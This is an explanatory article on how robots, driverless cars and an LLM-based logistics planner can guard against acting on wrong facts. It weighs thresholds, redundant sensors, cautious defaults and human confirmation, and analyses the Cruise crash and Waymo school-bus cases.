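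Small controllers can be verified directly. The controller in the hill-climbing test had two layers of 16 neurons, and earlier researchers had verified that it would drive the car to the top if it received the true position and speed. The perception network, however, had to process camera images of 400 by 600 pixels. Geng and colleagues say it is infeasible to analyze such networks directly in a system that keeps acting on its own readings, so they measured the errors statistically instead.

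Even with more computing power, a tool could not prove that M3 screws are always identified correctly, because nobody has a formula that states which arrangements of 240,000 pixels show one. It can only prove narrower claims, such as that no small change in brightness alters the answer for a particular photograph. If that answer is wrong, the proof shows that it will stay wrong under those changes.

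### What each safeguard costs

A confidence threshold is the simplest safeguard. If a manual check costs c and a wrong fact would cause damage d, the check is worth its cost whenever the confidence is below 1 − c/d. With a $2 check and $50 of damage, the threshold is 0.96, so the robot should have screw 12's thread checked. Thresholds cause many needless checks. In the invented calibration table, a threshold of 0.9 would hold back 500 of the 1,000 readings, including 310 correct ones, and still let 50 errors through. Engineers should also set a threshold for the whole plan, because five independent facts, each with a confidence of 0.9, are all true only 59% of the time.

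Facts from databases can replace the vision model's readings. If the parts feeder recorded the screw's thread and the tool changer recorded the tool type, and both records were correct, the chance that all five facts are right would rise from 43% to 74%. The factory then has to keep those records accurate, and a worker can still load the wrong screws into a feeder. Wickramarachchi and colleagues' system gives design-file facts a confidence of 1.00 by rule rather than by measurement.

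A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. If half of each sensor's misses occur when a parked van hides the pedestrian from both, both miss at least one in 200. A car that stops whenever either sensor detects someone also stops for either sensor's false alarms.

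A cautious default fills in a fact the machine lacks, for example by treating an unidentified object as a person. This causes extra stops and slows the work. Whether the cautious action is safer also depends on other facts. Hard braking, for example, is safer only if nobody is close behind.

Confirming the 500 readings held back by the threshold would take a person nearly three hours at 20 seconds each. People can also give the wrong answer, especially if they see a poor image or a badly worded question.

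### A planner that asks what the user wants

When a planner takes instructions in ordinary language, what the user wants may be uncertain. *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for planning airlifts that sorts each request into one of three goals: looking something up, changing the database, or making a plan. If it picks the wrong goal, the later checks will approve an answer that is valid for that goal but isn't what the user requested.

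A second network places each request in a space where requests with the same goal lie close together. The system measures the distance from a new request to the nearest group's centre, then looks at the calibration requests that were at least as close. If 76 of 80 such requests had that group's goal, the estimated chance of being right is 0.95. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the assistant asks the user a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time.

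The final version, based on GPT-4o-mini, identified the goal correctly 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model without the additions. It took 1.33 seconds instead of 1.20, not counting any wait for a user's reply. Much of the gain came from further training, so the difference does not measure the benefit of asking the user. Yang and colleagues also define accuracy over only the requests that pass the threshold. A system can raise that figure by asking more often, so an auditor also needs to know the share of requests that triggered a question.

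Calling the estimate a guarantee is too strong, because a request on the edge of a group gets the average success rate of all the requests nearer the centre, where mistakes are rarer.

One example shows why the user should decide what an ambiguous request means. A user writes that a blocked route between two airports "needs to be shown", which could mean displaying the block or recording it. The estimate for this wording is 0.607. It rises to 0.722 when an automatic rewrite turns the request into an order to mark the route as unavailable in the database. The new wording is clearer, but it may not be what the user meant.

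### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the laser scanners that the collision detector relied on. The software misjudged her position and recorded a side collision when the collision was frontal. Two false facts then shaped what the car did:

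| Fact in the system | Reality | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The collision was to the side | It was frontal | The car chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
| The car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop | It was already in the outermost lane | The car moved forward |

The second error came from a mislabelled lane edge on a map, so facts from a database can be wrong too.

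Exponent concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the car wrongly identifying a side collision, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It therefore blames perception and stored data. It found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, but it had limited time and did not evaluate every part of the design. According to a summary by the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, the recall that Cruise filed the next month also concerned the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still.

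Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more of the blame on planning. The car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker had connected. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but did not identify them. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a person's approval, and that a design must tolerate map errors because they are bound to happen.

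Exponent's findings support this criticism. When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it already had the most important information, that it might have hit someone. If a rule had required the car to stay still after any such collision, neither error would have caused harm. The rule would also leave more taxis blocking traffic after minor bumps, and the city had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing roads and emergency crews. But pulling over is a cautious default only when the system has ruled out a person under the car.

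### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a news report about a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta. In a later message to the company, NHTSA mentioned 19 documented cases in Austin.

Waymo recalled its software in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The report describes how the cars behaved but does not attribute the fault to perception. The cars had probably recognised the bus, since they had begun to respond correctly, and the mistake was more likely in deciding when they no longer had to wait. That decision still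 depends on perceiving the signals correctly from moment to moment.

In a January 2026 case, the wrong information came from a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

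The question is a weakness because it combines two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the record does not show which the worker meant. Waymo could ask about each fact separately and require the car's own sensor data to match the answers before the car moves. Cars would then wait longer behind buses with broken signals.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The review is also meant to establish the causes, which will determine what kind of repair can work. For example, changing the planner might stop a car from setting off without asking, but remote workers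 who give wrong answers would need training.
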